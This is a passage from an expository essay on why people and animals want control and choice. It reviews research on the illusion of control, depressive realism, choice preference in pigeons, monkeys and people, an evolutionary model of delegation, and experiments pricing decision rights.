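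One reply is that a false belief can only soothe someone who cares whether it is true, like the mother waiting for news of her son's ship. The people in the experiment by Geer and colleagues would have got no relief from believing that the switch changed the colour of a light in another room, because they did not care about the light. A defender of the substitution claim can accept this and say that people care about control only because it keeps them safe. But then people want to be safe, not just to feel safe, and a dummy switch does not protect them.

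Suppose a hospital patient has a button that she thinks delivers a painkiller. The button is disconnected, but a nurse gives her the drug on a schedule that happens to match her presses. She is just as calm as she would be with a working button, and in no more pain. Most people in her place would object if they found out, but this is a judgement about an imagined case. The experiments with dummy switches and settings measured how people felt while they still believed the controls worked, not how much they minded afterwards.

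Her objection could have three causes. The staff lied to her, and she might resent that even if she had never cared about the button. She also loses her peace of mind when she finds out, so a defender of the substitution claim can say she is angry about that loss. And she may mind that she was never in charge of her own pain relief, but only this cause counts against the substitution claim.

A better test would be to let her choose between a connected button and a disconnected one before she has anything to lose. She would know that she would soon forget her choice and that her pain, medication and peace of mind would be the same either way. She would also have to be sure that nothing could go wrong that a working button would fix, since otherwise she might choose it for safety. Nobody would have lied to her, and she would give up no relief by choosing the disconnected button. If she still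 cared which one she got, she would want something that the feeling of control cannot supply.

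## Lottery tickets and whether belief in control is an illusion

The hospital patient choosing between two buttons knew how much control each would give her. People often misjudge how much control a choice gives them, and according to the illusion claim, that is why they want to decide. People have an illusion of control when they overestimate their influence over events, especially chance events. Langer (1975) named the phenomenon in *The Illusion of Control*, a year before she and Rodin published their nursing-home study.

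In Langer's best-known experiment, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. As Clark and Wohl (2021) describe in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, 27 buyers picked their own card, and the experimenter gave each of the other 26 a card that matched a chooser's. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy back the tickets and asked each owner to name a price. The choosers asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

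Langer concluded that the choosers thought they were more likely to win. She argued that people confuse chance with skill. Choosing well, knowing the game and putting in effort all help in a game of skill, so people become too confident when a game of chance has similar features. In another of her experiments, nobody chose a ticket, but some people learned their three lottery numbers over several days and others learned them all at once. She then let them swap their ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers over several days, 64 per cent kept the original ticket, compared with 32 per cent of the others.

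These results strongly influenced the study of gambling. Therapists who treat problem gamblers often try to correct the belief that a player can influence chance. Some slot machines encourage this belief with a button that seems to stop the reels, although the machine determines the outcome when the reels start to spin.

### Other reasons to keep a ticket

A high asking price shows that someone wants to keep her ticket, but not that she expects it to win. She may like the card because she picked her favourite player. She may also fear the regret of selling a ticket she picked herself and then watching it win. Clark and Wohl add that people may enjoy a prize more if they feel they brought it about. If so, the higher price reflected a desire for control rather than a false belief.

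Some buyers may also have already believed that some players were luckier than others. Buyers with such beliefs who chose their own card would get one they thought lucky, while those who were given a card by the experimenter usually would not. The choosers would then be more confident because they held a card they thought lucky, rather than because they had chosen it.

It is also unclear how reliable the original result is. According to *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, Kühberger and three colleagues tried to reproduce the effect of choice in four experiments in 1995, and all four failed. But Wohl and Enzle found in *The deployment of personal luck* (2002) that people who had a choice in a game of chance felt luckier and rated their chances of winning higher.

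### Three identical boxes

In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people and expected to confirm Langer's effect. The first nine used dice, a roulette wheel and chocolates, and choosing did not make people more confident of a good result in any of them. In one, each person received 50 cents and could bet any part of it on a number from 1 to 6. People who picked their number and people who received one at random both bet 21 cents on average.

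Bets might be too crude a measure to detect a small illusion of control. To check this, the researchers ran a lottery in which some numbers were more likely to win and people could see which ones. People who could choose their number bet 25 cents, compared with 20 cents for people who couldn't. When all the numbers had equal odds, both groups bet 18 cents.

Choice did affect people's estimates when the researchers hid a prize in one of several identical boxes and asked for exact probabilities. With three boxes, people who chose their box gave it a 35.6 per cent chance on average, compared with 32.1 per cent among people who were assigned one. But earlier beliefs about the boxes could explain this difference. Suppose a woman wrongly thinks that the middle box has a 50 per cent chance of holding the prize and the others 25 per cent each. If she can choose, she takes the middle box and reports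 a 50 per cent chance. If a computer assigns her a box at random, she reports 33 per cent on average. Many people like her would make the choosers look overconfident even if choosing had no effect on their beliefs.

The last experiment separated these explanations. The researchers showed 598 people three identical boxes on a screen and told them that a computer would pick the winning one at random, with an equal chance for each. One group estimated every box's chances before anyone had a box, another after picking a box, and a third after the computer had assigned them one. The researchers then looked at each person's highest estimate. For the woman in the example, this is 50 per cent whether or not she gets to choose. If choosing caused an illusion, the highest estimate would be higher among people who had just chosen, but it averaged 38.0 per cent before anyone had a box, 37.3 per cent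 after a choice and 40.6 per cent after an assignment.

Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, repeated this experiment with 3,064 people. They counted how many gave any box a chance outside 33 to 34 per cent. This was 22.0 per cent of people who had chosen a box, 22.2 per cent of those assigned one and 20.7 per cent of those who did not have one yet. The data from the first two groups were 50 times as likely if choosing had no effect as if it had one.

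Superstition predicted these uneven beliefs much better. Monson and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with 11 statements such as "Your birthday affects your destiny". Each extra point on this scale was associated with about 9 per cent higher odds of thinking the boxes unequal. Gamblers in general were no more likely than other people to think so, but gamblers with more symptoms of a gambling problem were.

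Both teams used short tasks with small prizes, and neither tested competition, familiarity or active involvement. A longer or more absorbing game might still produce an illusion. Clark and Wohl also wonder whether Klusowski and colleagues are attacking a straw man. Lottery players often choose family birthdays because they already think of those numbers as special, and in Clark and Wohl's view, choice is one of several things that can amplify an almost magical belief that the game involves more than chance. That may be true of real lotteries, but choosing did not amplify any such belief in the box experiments.

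It matters less for the illusion claim whether the false belief comes before or after the choice. The woman who thinks the middle box is lucky wrongly believes that choosing improves her chances, so she overestimates her influence and has a reason to want the choice. The claim could therefore be true of the roughly one-fifth of people who hold such beliefs. The others thought the boxes were equal, so if they wanted to choose, they must have had another reason.

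Some participants may not have wanted to choose. In one of the chocolate experiments, Klusowski and colleagues let 152 people either pick one of four identical-looking chocolates or get one at random, and 69 per cent chose the random option.

### Lights, buttons and depression

People do overestimate their control when events seem to reward their actions. Langer and Roth found in 1975 that people who won often at the start of a chance task thought they were better at predicting its outcomes. Eben, Chen and colleagues later reproduced this online in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, though the effect was smaller than they expected. In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, participants claimed more control over a light bulb the more often it lit up, although nothing they did affected it.

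People can easily overestimate their control, because someone who presses a button on every trial never finds out how often the light would have come on without her. If it comes on 75 per cent of the time, the button seems to work quite well.

*Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* describes a 1979 experiment by Alloy and Abramson. On each trial, students decided whether to press a button, and a light came on some of the time whether or not they pressed it. Mildly depressed students were better at recognising that they had no control, while the others overestimated their control. Psychologists named this pattern depressive realism, and some suggested that a false sense of control helps protect people from depression.

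*Illusions of causality* offers an explanation that does not require a protective illusion. Depressed people tend to be more passive, so they press the button less often and see what happens when they leave it alone.

Depression may not make people more realistic about how much control they have. In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) gave 246 people online and 134 students a task similar to the one in the 1979 study. In the online group, people with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control more. Among the students, depression did not predict any particular bias. InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic* notes some debate over whether this was a direct replication of the 1979 study.

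Other evidence is mixed. In *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, people with few symptoms of depression rated their control over an uncontrollable outcome at 14.9 on average, while those with more symptoms rated it at 1.2, close to the correct answer of zero. The difference was barely statistically significant. A meta-analysis by Moore (2012) found that depressed and non-depressed people were both too positive on average, and that the gap between them was very small in studies that compared people's answers with an objective standard.

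Even a robust depressive realism effect would have given the illusion claim only some indirect support. If people who see how little control they have also lose the drive to act, a false belief in control might sustain the desire for it. But depression weakens many desires, including ones unrelated to beliefs about control, so the effect would not have shown that the belief sustains the desire.

A more basic problem is that people have no control in nearly all of these experiments, so they can hardly make any mistake except to overestimate it. Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore varied the level of control in a 2011 study, which Collins describes in *The illusion of the illusion of control*. People clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen, and the clicks worked at different rates for different groups. People whose clicks worked 0 or 15 per cent of the time overestimated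 their control. Those whose clicks worked 85 per cent of the time underestimated it, and those whose clicks always worked judged it accurately. People seem to have a general difficulty in judging control, with no consistent bias towards overestimating it.

The original data warrant some caution. Other researchers have questioned the data in several of Gino's papers, and Moore states that Gino handled all the data files for this one. He wrote this on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors describe how they collected their joint data, and added that a direct replication of one of the paper's three studies has largely reproduced the results.

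Overestimating control can also be less harmful than underestimating it. Steiner (2018) uses a mathematical model to show that when people cannot avoid misperceiving their situation, the least harmful errors can include an illusion of control. For example, pressing a "door close" button that doesn't work in a lift wastes a second, but wrongly assuming that an alarm button doesn't work could do much more harm.

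### Believing one has chosen

Magicians exploit a different mistake. In the Criss-Cross force, a spectator cuts a pack of cards wherever she likes and puts the top half on the table. The magician lays the bottom half across it, distracts her with a question, then lifts the upper half away and tells her to take the card she cut to. But the card she takes was on top of the pack before she cut it.

Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *The apparent action causation*, performed the trick on 30 people, and only two realised that their cut had made no difference. Another 30 people got the card they had cut to. Across both groups, people rated their control over the card at 47 out of 100 on average, and the researchers found no sign that one group felt more in control than the other. A middling rating seems fair for the second group, because their cuts determined the card but they could not aim for a particular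 one.

People can also be wrong about which option they chose. Pailhès and Kuhn describe a 2005 experiment in which Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces, asked which they preferred, and then secretly swapped the photographs. Most people did not notice, and some explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had in fact rejected.

People can also be wrong about when they chose. In *A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice*, Bear and Bloom asked people to quickly choose one of several options before a randomly selected one stood out. When it stood out very soon after people thought they had chosen, they reported having picked it more often than chance would predict. The later event had influenced a choice they experienced as coming first.

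Choosing is still worth wanting even if people sometimes wrongly believe they have chosen. An art collector who buys a forged Vermeer is mistaken about what he owns, but not about whether it would be good to own a real one. If nobody ever really chose anything, people would want something they could not have. But these experiments rely on sleight of hand and very quick choices, so they give little reason to think that a woman who spends a month considering a job offer is wrong to believe she made the decision.

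### Correcting the belief

Overestimating control discredits the desire for it only if the desire would disappear once the person learned the truth. Someone who overestimates her savings is not wrong to want money. A woman might always play her daughter's birthday in the lottery. If she would happily let the machine pick after learning that every set of numbers is equally likely to win, she wanted to choose only because of her mistake. If she would still prefer the birthday, she has some other reason, such as affection for her daughter.

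The most direct evidence on this comes from the shapes experiment, in which overconfidence explained only a small part of the money people gave up to make the pick themselves. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also found that participants knew which of their decisions about delegating were good. So at least some people seem to have made the pick themselves knowing it would cost them money.

Teaching people about chance provides weaker evidence. Clark and Wohl describe a statistics course that covered the mathematics of gambling. The students did better in a test at the end of term but did not change how much they gambled. The desire for control could have persisted after the false belief was corrected. But gamblers also want money and excitement, and a student who knows the odds in an exam may not think about them in a casino.

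Clark and Wohl also report that telling people to think analytically can reduce the illusion of control. Researchers could therefore weaken the illusion in some people but not others and see which group was more willing to let someone else decide. The box experiments would also work for this, because people's estimates show whether they think the boxes are equal. If people who believed one box was lucky wanted to choose and the rest did not care, the illusion claim would be right about boxes, though the desire to run one's own life might still have other sources.

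Correcting a belief about control could also strengthen the desire for it. The people whose clicks worked 85 per cent of the time underestimated their control. Someone who similarly underestimates her influence over her health or her work may be too ready to leave decisions to others, and would have more reason to want control if she knew how much influence she had.

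## Animals and people who choose to choose, and why selection might favour it

Choice preference is the tendency to pick an option that leads to a further choice over an equally rewarded one that does not. Psychologists measure it with a two-stage task. An animal or person first picks one of two branches, one leading to two or more options and the other to only one. If every option gives the same reward, a subject that keeps taking the branch with more options seems to like choosing. The evolutionary case relies heavily on this task because animals can do it, and they have not been taught to value freedom.

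### Pigeons, hens and monkeys

Catania (1975), in *Freedom and knowledge*, tested pigeons in a box with six keys. Pecking one of two white keys eventually lit two more keys, and the bird could get food by pecking either of them. Pecking the other white key eventually lit only one more key. The pigeons pecked more at the white key that led to two keys.

Two lit keys are also brighter and more varied than one. Catania and Sagvolden (1980), in *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, controlled for this by lighting four keys on both branches. Only green keys produced food. The free branch had three green keys and one red, and the forced branch had one green and three red. The pigeons still preferred the free branch. Goldsmith (2013), in *Choosing to Choose*, replicated Catania's original result in hens, and Voss and Homzie had earlier found a similar preference in rats.

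An animal may prefer to choose simply because choosing gets it what it likes more often. The review *Choice, control, and animal welfare* describes an experiment in which Perdue and colleagues tried to remove this advantage. Monkeys could pick an icon that let them decide the order of their tasks, or one that made them follow a computer's order. They preferred to decide, even when the computer copied the order they had chosen before. The copying may not have removed the advantage entirely, since a monkey can tire of a task it used to put first.

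The pigeon results have a similar weakness. A pigeon that likes pecking the left-hand key will prefer the free branch even if it doesn't care about having a choice, because the free branch always includes that key, while the forced branch may light only the right-hand one. *The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference* (2026) tested this explanation with 11 pigeons, which got food half the time whatever they pecked. Three preferred to have a choice, seven were roughly indifferent and one preferred not to have a choice. Two of the first three also strongly favoured one key position, so only one bird showed a preference for choice that liking a particular position could not easily explain. In other experiments, pigeons moved towards whichever branch they had not experienced recently, so novelty may matter too.

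### How much reward people give up for a choice

Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, gave people a computer version of the task. The options were abstract pictures, each with its own chance of producing a reward, a large green euro sign. On the free branch, people picked one of two pictures. On the forced branch, the computer indicated which picture to select. People practised both branches beforehand, so they had a good idea of how likely each picture was to produce a reward.

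In the first experiment, 58 people took the free branch 64 per cent of the time. In the most informative block, the forced picture always paid, one of the free pictures always paid, and the other never did. People still took the free branch 66 per cent of the time, even though they occasionally picked the wrong picture there and so earned slightly less. Curiosity is a poor explanation, because they had nothing left to learn about the pictures.

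This block also counts against the idea that choice preference is a side effect of how people learn. Many learning rules value a branch by its best option, and random errors tend to make the highest of several estimates too high. Suppose two pictures each give a reward half the time, and a learner's estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The higher of the two estimates is 0.6 three times out of four, so it averages 0.55, while the estimate for a single picture averages 0.5. The learner would then prefer the free branch without liking choice itself. But if one picture always gives a reward and the other never does, practice removes most of these errors, and a preference caused by them should disappear.

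In a second experiment, 36 other people could earn more by giving up the choice. The better free picture paid 75 per cent of the time throughout. When the forced picture paid equally often, people took the free branch on 68 per cent of trials. This fell to 49 per cent when the forced picture paid 85 per cent of the time, and to 39 per cent when it paid 95 per cent. Munuera and colleagues estimated that the branches were equally attractive when the forced picture paid 88 per cent of the time. So, on average, people would accept a 13-percentage-point lower chance of a reward to pick between a good picture and a bad one. Mistaken beliefs about the odds do not explain this, because people's estimates were about equally accurate for both branches.

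However, the rewards were only symbols. The researchers told participants that €10 of their €40 payment depended on performing every trial correctly, but paid everyone the full amount. Munuera and colleagues acknowledge that paying participants for each reward might have weakened or even abolished the preference.

People also differed a good deal in whether they preferred to choose. Of the 41 people in the first experiment who preferred the free branch, 33 were best fitted by a model that added a fixed bonus to any reward they had picked for themselves. But 28 per cent of all participants seemed to give weight to the worst possible outcome on the free branch, and they avoided that branch more as the difference between the pictures grew. In Klusowski and colleagues' chocolate experiment, most people also preferred a random chocolate to one they picked.

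The third experiment tested whether people liked choosing because it gave them control. Every picture now paid 75 per cent of the time. In some blocks, the computer swapped the selected picture for the other one on 15 or 30 per cent of trials, on both branches. If people wanted to control which picture came up, they should have taken the free branch less often in these blocks. They took it 69 per cent of the time without swaps, and this fell by 2.4 points when 15 per cent of trials were swapped and by 5.4 points when 30 per cent were. Falls this small could easily be due to chance.

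Swaps made people less likely to return to the free branch after a forced trial, but people who had just taken the free branch went on taking it as often as before. After a swap, they tended to repeat their previous pick whether or not it had paid. Munuera and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to hold on to control. People may instead have cared more about making the pick than about its effect, like the participants who refused to delegate in the shapes experiment. All the pictures paid the same, so nobody could influence the reward even without swaps. The experiment had only 36 participants, so it could also have missed a modest loss of interest in the free branch.

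### Choices between different things

A choice is more useful when the options lead to different results. Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, tested whether people prefer such choices. They asked 24 students to imagine gambling in a casino with four slot machines that paid out coloured tokens. In each round, a student picked a room with two of the machines and had to stay there for six plays. In some rooms, both machines gave the same mix of tokens, such as 70 per cent green and 30 per cent red. In others, one machine gave mostly green tokens and the other mostly blue.

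Instrumental divergence is a measure of how much the results of the available actions differ. If P₁ and P₂ are the two machines' token probabilities and M is the average of the two, it equals

½ Σ P₁ log₂(P₁/M) + ½ Σ P₂ log₂(P₂/M),

summed over the token colours. It is zero when the machines are alike. When one machine gives green, red and blue with probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the other with probabilities 0, 0.3 and 0.7, it is 0.7 bits.

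In most rounds, green and blue tokens were worth $2 and red ones $1, which made every machine worth $1.70 a play. The students still preferred rooms where the machines differed. In a second experiment with 24 other students, the computer played in one of the two rooms on offer, alternating between the machines. The students no longer favoured different machines when the computer would be playing them. They also preferred playing for themselves more strongly when the machines differed than when they were alike.

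Mistry and Liljeholm suggest that flexible control may have intrinsic value, but a student who cared only about winning would also prefer rooms with different machines and want to play them herself. The value of the tokens changed every few rounds, always after the students had committed to a room. If blue tokens fell to $1 and red ones rose to $3, the mostly green machine was worth $2.30 a play and the mostly blue one $1.60. A student with one of each could switch to the better machine, while a student with two mostly blue ones could not.

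The same arithmetic weakens the evidence that students gave up money for control. The students showed no clear preference between a room of identical machines worth $2.30 a play and a room of different machines worth $1.95. Mistry and Liljeholm take this as a sign that control made up for the lower value. But $1.95 is the average of the two machines, and a student who stuck to the better one would get $2.30 in either room. The money was also imaginary. Mistry and Liljeholm acknowledge that the preference might have been weaker or absent if the tokens had kept their values. Their experiments are good evidence that people like useful choices, but the block in which Munuera and colleagues left nothing to chance is better evidence that people like choice beyond its usefulness.

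### The case that the desire is innate

In *Born to Choose*, Leotti and colleagues argue that believing one has control is useful, that animals and people like having choices and suffer when they lose them, and that choosing engages brain regions involved in reward and emotion. The desire for control appears in animals and in infants too young to have absorbed any cultural ideal of freedom, so the researchers conclude that people are born with it.

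The benefits of feeling in control give selection something to favour, but people could enjoy them without wanting to decide anything.

Leotti and colleagues argue that losing choice causes distress, citing rodents that develop ulcers and release stress hormones when experimenters restrain them painlessly. They also note that captive species with large natural ranges pace more and lose more of their young than other captive species, a pattern that does not hold in the wild. Captive animals pace less when they gain access to another part of their enclosure. These findings could be evidence of a need for choice, but a restrained rodent may react as if a predator had caught it, and an animal with more room gets more exercise and variety as well as more choice. A better test would be to give two groups of animals the same extra space for the same hours, but let only one group decide when to use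 it.

The infant evidence, from a 2003 study by Sullivan and Lewis, is more specific. The four-month-olds who became upset when they lost control of a reward were still getting it, so a lack of rewards can't explain their distress. But they may have been upset because a rule they had learned had stopped working. A baby who had learned that a light always came before music might be just as upset when the music started to come at random, though she had never controlled either. The infants had also had some control already, so they may have learned to want it.

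Leotti and colleagues add that children who have learned a skill, such as feeding themselves, resist adults who try to take over. Very young children in diverse cultures also seem to value personal autonomy highly, so the desire is unlikely to come from one culture's ideals. But a child who insists on holding the spoon has already learned that she can use it, and may also have learned that feeding herself is quicker or more fun.

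The striatum, a brain region that responds to rewards, is more active when people win something by choosing than when they win it without a choice. *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning* confirmed an earlier finding that the striatum also responds when people expect to choose, and found a weaker response in people with more symptoms of depression. This is good evidence that choosing is rewarding, but the striatum also responds to money, which people learn to value, so its response to choice doesn't show that the desire to choose is innate. *Reward Sensitivity Enhances Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Activation during Free Choice* raises the possibility that people value a choice because they expect it to get them the best option, and they could have learned to expect this from experience.

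Leotti and colleagues accept that experience and culture can change the desire, and that people sometimes do not want to choose. In one experiment they describe, shoppers were more likely to buy jam when they had six kinds to choose from than when they had 24 or 30. In a survey of 823 people about health care, 95.6 per cent said that having choices was extremely important, but only 30.3 per cent said the same about making them. Most of these people seem to have wanted to be able to step in more than they wanted to decide. In the two-stage task, by contrast, people who took the free branch had to make the choice themselves.

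### Why a bonus for choosing could evolve

Suppose an animal can visit only one of two patches, and each independently holds food with probability 0.5. If the animal can see both patches and pick one, it goes hungry only when both are empty, so it eats with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If it is assigned a patch at random, it eats with probability 0.5. Being able to choose therefore gives it 50% more food on average.

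The gain from having a choice depends on whether the animal can tell a full patch from an empty one. If it can't, it eats with probability 0.5 whether or not it has a choice. The gain also disappears if the patches are always full or empty together, because then it makes no difference which one the animal picks.

Real animals sometimes pick the wrong patch. Exactly one patch holds food half the time, both do a quarter of the time, and neither does a quarter of the time. The choice matters only when exactly one holds food. An animal that picks correctly in that case with probability q eats with probability 0.25 + 0.5q, which is 0.65 if q is 0.8.

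Now suppose that another animal with perfect eyesight offers to choose. If this delegate is loyal, the first animal eats with probability 0.75. If the delegate is opposed to it, perhaps because it wants the food for itself, it picks the empty patch whenever it can, and the first animal eats with probability 0.25. If d is the chance that the delegate is disloyal, delegating yields

0.75(1 − d) + 0.25d = 0.75 − 0.5d.

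This is more than 0.65 only if d is below 0.2. The limit equals the animal's own error rate, because a disloyal delegate always picks wrongly when the choice matters and a loyal one never does. An animal that picked wrongly only 5 per cent of the time should accept no more than a 5 per cent risk of disloyalty. A delegate that might be careless is less dangerous than one that might be hostile. If the bad delegate picked at random, the animal would do better by delegating at any risk below 0.4.

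An animal that knew all these numbers could work out when to choose and when to delegate, so it would not need to like choosing. But animals rarely know them, and selection could have compensated by giving them a small extra reward for choosing, like the bonus in Munuera and colleagues' models. This bonus would be an evolved heuristic, a disposition that selection favoured because it usually helped animals survive or reproduce in past conditions.

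Suppose choosing raises an animal's chance of eating by 0.15 in nine situations out of ten and doesn't change it in the tenth, but always takes time and effort equivalent to a 0.02 drop in that chance. An animal that always chooses gains 0.115 on average. An animal that skipped only the useless choices would gain just 0.002 more, and it would lose more than that if it also skipped one useful choice in 50. A simple liking for choice would therefore do nearly as well as a perfect calculation and better than a slightly faulty one. It would also lead an animal to choose when choosing brought no benefit, as people did when both branches could give a reward every time.

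The example shows how such a bonus could evolve, but an animal could also learn to like choosing from the same rewards. If the free branch yields 0.65 and the forced branch yields 0.5, any animal that learns from rewards will come to prefer the free branch without inheriting a special liking for it.

### What the wish to decide might be for

Choosing could help with more than finding food. Mistry and Liljeholm propose that it keeps options open. A thirsty animal wants water now and may want food in an hour, so it does best when different actions bring different things. In another experiment described in *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, capuchin monkeys behaved as if open options mattered to them. Each icon they left unselected shrank until it vanished, and they sometimes selected the one they liked less to keep it on the screen.

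Choosing could also help an animal to learn. Munuera and colleagues suggest that a taste for choice may lead animals to explore and so learn skills they can use elsewhere. Animals often work for food even when identical free food lies in a nearby dish, which makes sense if working teaches them something. Leotti and colleagues emphasise safety more, since control seems to reduce an animal's response to stress. A fourth possibility is that the desire for control protects against domination, since anyone who decides for others can favour themselves, like the disloyal delegate at the patches.

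These proposals differ in when they predict the wish to decide will be strongest, and in how useful they imply it still is when a delegate is competent and loyal.

| Function | When the wish should be strongest | What is left for it to do with a competent, loyal delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping options open | Actions lead to different results and needs change | Little, if the delegate keeps up with changing needs |
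| Learning | The situation is new and the skill is useful elsewhere | A good deal, until the learner has mastered the skill |
| Safety | Harm threatens | Little, if the delegate will be there when needed |
| Resistance to domination | The delegate could gain by deciding badly for someone else | Little for now, but the delegate could change sides, so it is worth being able to take the decision back |

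In the forced branch of Munuera and colleagues' first experiment, a computer chose for people much as a competent and loyal delegate would. In the block without chance, it always selected a picture that paid, as people had seen during practice. Their needs did not change, nothing threatened them, and the computer had nothing to gain. They had already learned which pictures paid and would never see those pictures again after the block. People still chose the free branch two-thirds of the time, although choosing for themselves did little to serve any of the four functions. A crude bonus for choosing would produce this behaviour whichever function it had evolved to serve, but so would a habit learned from a lifetime of useful choices.

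Other results help to distinguish the possible functions of choosing. People's preference for the free branch held steady in most blocks, and it rose in the one where every picture paid only half the time. If they chose in order to learn, the preference should have faded as the task became familiar. Ly and colleagues describe people who preferred to choose when they could only lose money, but Munuera and colleagues found the same preference when people could only gain. If people chose for safety, they should have preferred choice mainly when they could lose something.

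Resistance to domination can't explain why a pigeon pecks at one key instead of another, because nobody else would be deciding against the bird's interests. It better fits the behaviour of children who push away a parent's hand. Researchers could test this explanation by asking people to hand a decision to either another person or a random device, with the same outcomes, and seeing whether they were more reluctant to hand it to the person. People who wanted only to learn or to keep their options open should not care which one decided.

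### Adaptation, learning and culture

Culture can't be the only source of choice preference, because pigeons, hens, rats and monkeys show it too. But culture probably does affect which decisions people want to make themselves. Leotti and colleagues note that cultures may differ in which decisions they consider personal, even if children everywhere want some say.

It is much harder to tell whether animals inherit the preference or learn it. Catania and Sagvolden recognised in 1980 that animals may have evolved to prefer free choice because those that preferred it survived, or they may learn that whatever they want at the moment is more often available when they have a choice. Any animal that has fed itself has had plenty of chances to learn this.

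Early experience affects how animals respond to control. Ly and colleagues describe young primates that could control when they got things they liked, and others that got the same things regardless of what they did. Those with control later coped more actively with stress, were less anxious and explored more. This does not show that the desire for control is learned, since the second group may have wanted control just as much but expected to have less.

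The range of species that prefer to choose is weaker evidence of an inherited desire for choice than it seems. Birds and mammals have evolved separately for more than 300 million years. They could both have inherited this desire from a common ancestor, or have evolved it independently. But they also share a general ability to learn from rewards, and most live where choosing is beneficial. That would be enough to give them similar preferences even without an inherited desire for choice.

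The evidence therefore strongly supports an evolved ability to notice and learn from the effects of one's actions, but it does not settle whether selection also favoured a liking for choice itself. The argument that it did is plausible and mathematically sound, but none of these experiments measured whether the preference runs in families or helps animals survive.

Researchers could test whether chicks learn to prefer choosing by raising them where choosing never brought better food than they would have got anyway. If the chicks still preferred the free branch when they first met the two-stage task, they could not have learned the preference from its benefits. If they began to prefer it only after choosing had brought them better food, selection would have produced the ability to learn, and each chick would have learned the preference from experience.

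## Paying to keep a decision, from laboratory bets to AI delegation

In the experiments with pictures and slot machines, the rewards people gave up in order to choose were symbols and imaginary money. Economists have run similar experiments with real payments. They measure how much people will pay to keep a decision right, the authority to make a particular decision, beyond its effect on their earnings. This excess is the right's residual value. Economists call it intrinsic value, but it is only what remains after they have accounted for the money, and people could have many reasons for paying it.

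Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) used the term "control premium" for the earnings that people sacrifice to rely on themselves. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) reports that participants in Owens and colleagues' experiment earned money if a quiz answer was correct, and that they relied too much on their own answers and too little on a partner's. But people easily overrate their own answers, so an experimenter needs to know what each person believed about the answers to measure the premium. Bartling and colleagues designed a method that doesn't require this knowledge.

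### How to price a decision right

Participants play in pairs, one as the principal and the other as the agent. The principal starts with the right to run a project that can succeed or fail. The project has two versions, one better for her and one better for the agent. Whoever ends up with the decision right picks the version and an effort level between 0 and 100. The effort level sets the percentage chance of success, and the person who picks it has to pay for it.

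In one of the ten games, success earns the principal 220 points in her own version and 190 in the agent's, and failure earns her 100 in either. An effort of E costs E²/100 points. If she keeps the decision, her best effort is 60, which costs 36 points and leaves her with

0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136

on average. If she delegates, she pays nothing for effort. An agent who chooses his own version and an effort of 40 would earn her 0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100, which is also 136. A principal who cared only about her average earnings should therefore delegate to an agent who would try harder than 40 and keep the decision from one who would try less.

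The experimenters ask her for the lowest effort she would accept from the agent. He chooses his effort without seeing her answer, and he receives the right to decide only if his effort is at least as high as her minimum. Her best answer is the effort at which she would be indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it. A higher minimum could make her keep the decision when she would rather delegate it, and a lower one could make her delegate it when she would rather keep it. This is true whatever effort she expects from him, so expecting little gives her no reason to raise the minimum.

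Suppose she asks for 60. Delegating at that effort would earn her 154 points on average, so she treats 136 points with the decision right as equal to 154 without it. If she doesn't mind risk, the right has a residual value of 18 points.

Most people do mind risk, and the two options differ in risk, so the experimenters turn her choices into two lotteries. The control lottery matches what she would face if she kept the decision, with a 60 per cent chance of 184 points and a 40 per cent chance of 64. The delegation lottery matches what she would face if the agent just met her minimum, with a 60 per cent chance of 190 points and a 40 per cent chance of 100. Each lottery also pays another participant what the agent would have received, in case she cares about that.

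Later in the session, she sees both lotteries among many others, and nobody tells her that they come from her own choices. For each one she states her certainty equivalent, the smallest sure payment she would accept instead of playing. A computer then draws an amount at random. She receives that amount if it is at least what she asked for, and otherwise she plays the lottery, so it pays her to answer honestly. The residual value of the decision right is

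certainty equivalent of the delegation lottery − certainty equivalent of the control lottery.

If she had cared only about the payoffs when she set her minimum, she would value the two lotteries equally. Bartling and colleagues found that people valued the delegation lotteries 16.7 per cent more on average, and that a large majority put a positive value on the decision right. This gap was bigger when more money was at stake, so people were not just paying a fixed amount for the pleasure of deciding. It was also bigger when the agent's interests were closer to the principal's, which would be surprising if people kept decisions to protect themselves from others.

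A principal could also ask for 60 by mistake. She would choose 60 herself, so she might expect the same of the agent and forget that she would no longer be paying for the effort. This mistake would produce a residual even in someone who cared only about money, and the residual would be larger when interests were aligned. But it probably isn't the whole explanation, because in four of the ten games the effort she would choose herself is also the correct minimum for someone who cares only about average earnings. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in a study also called *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment with 60 principals in Cologne and found a positive residual in all ten games, averaging 17.0 per cent.

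Both research teams also gave participants a task that measures the illusion of control. Participants with a stronger illusion did not value the decision right more. This counts against the illusion claim, to the extent that one short task can detect the illusion.

### Independence, power and self-reliance

Bartling and colleagues suspected that people wanted power over others or freedom from their interference. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) tested this in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* by changing the agent. They analysed the choices of 274 principals, all students in France or Japan. Some faced another student, and others faced a computer program that always picked the agent's version of the project and chose its effort at random. A third group faced the same program, but it decided on behalf of a student who received the agent's payoff and had no say.

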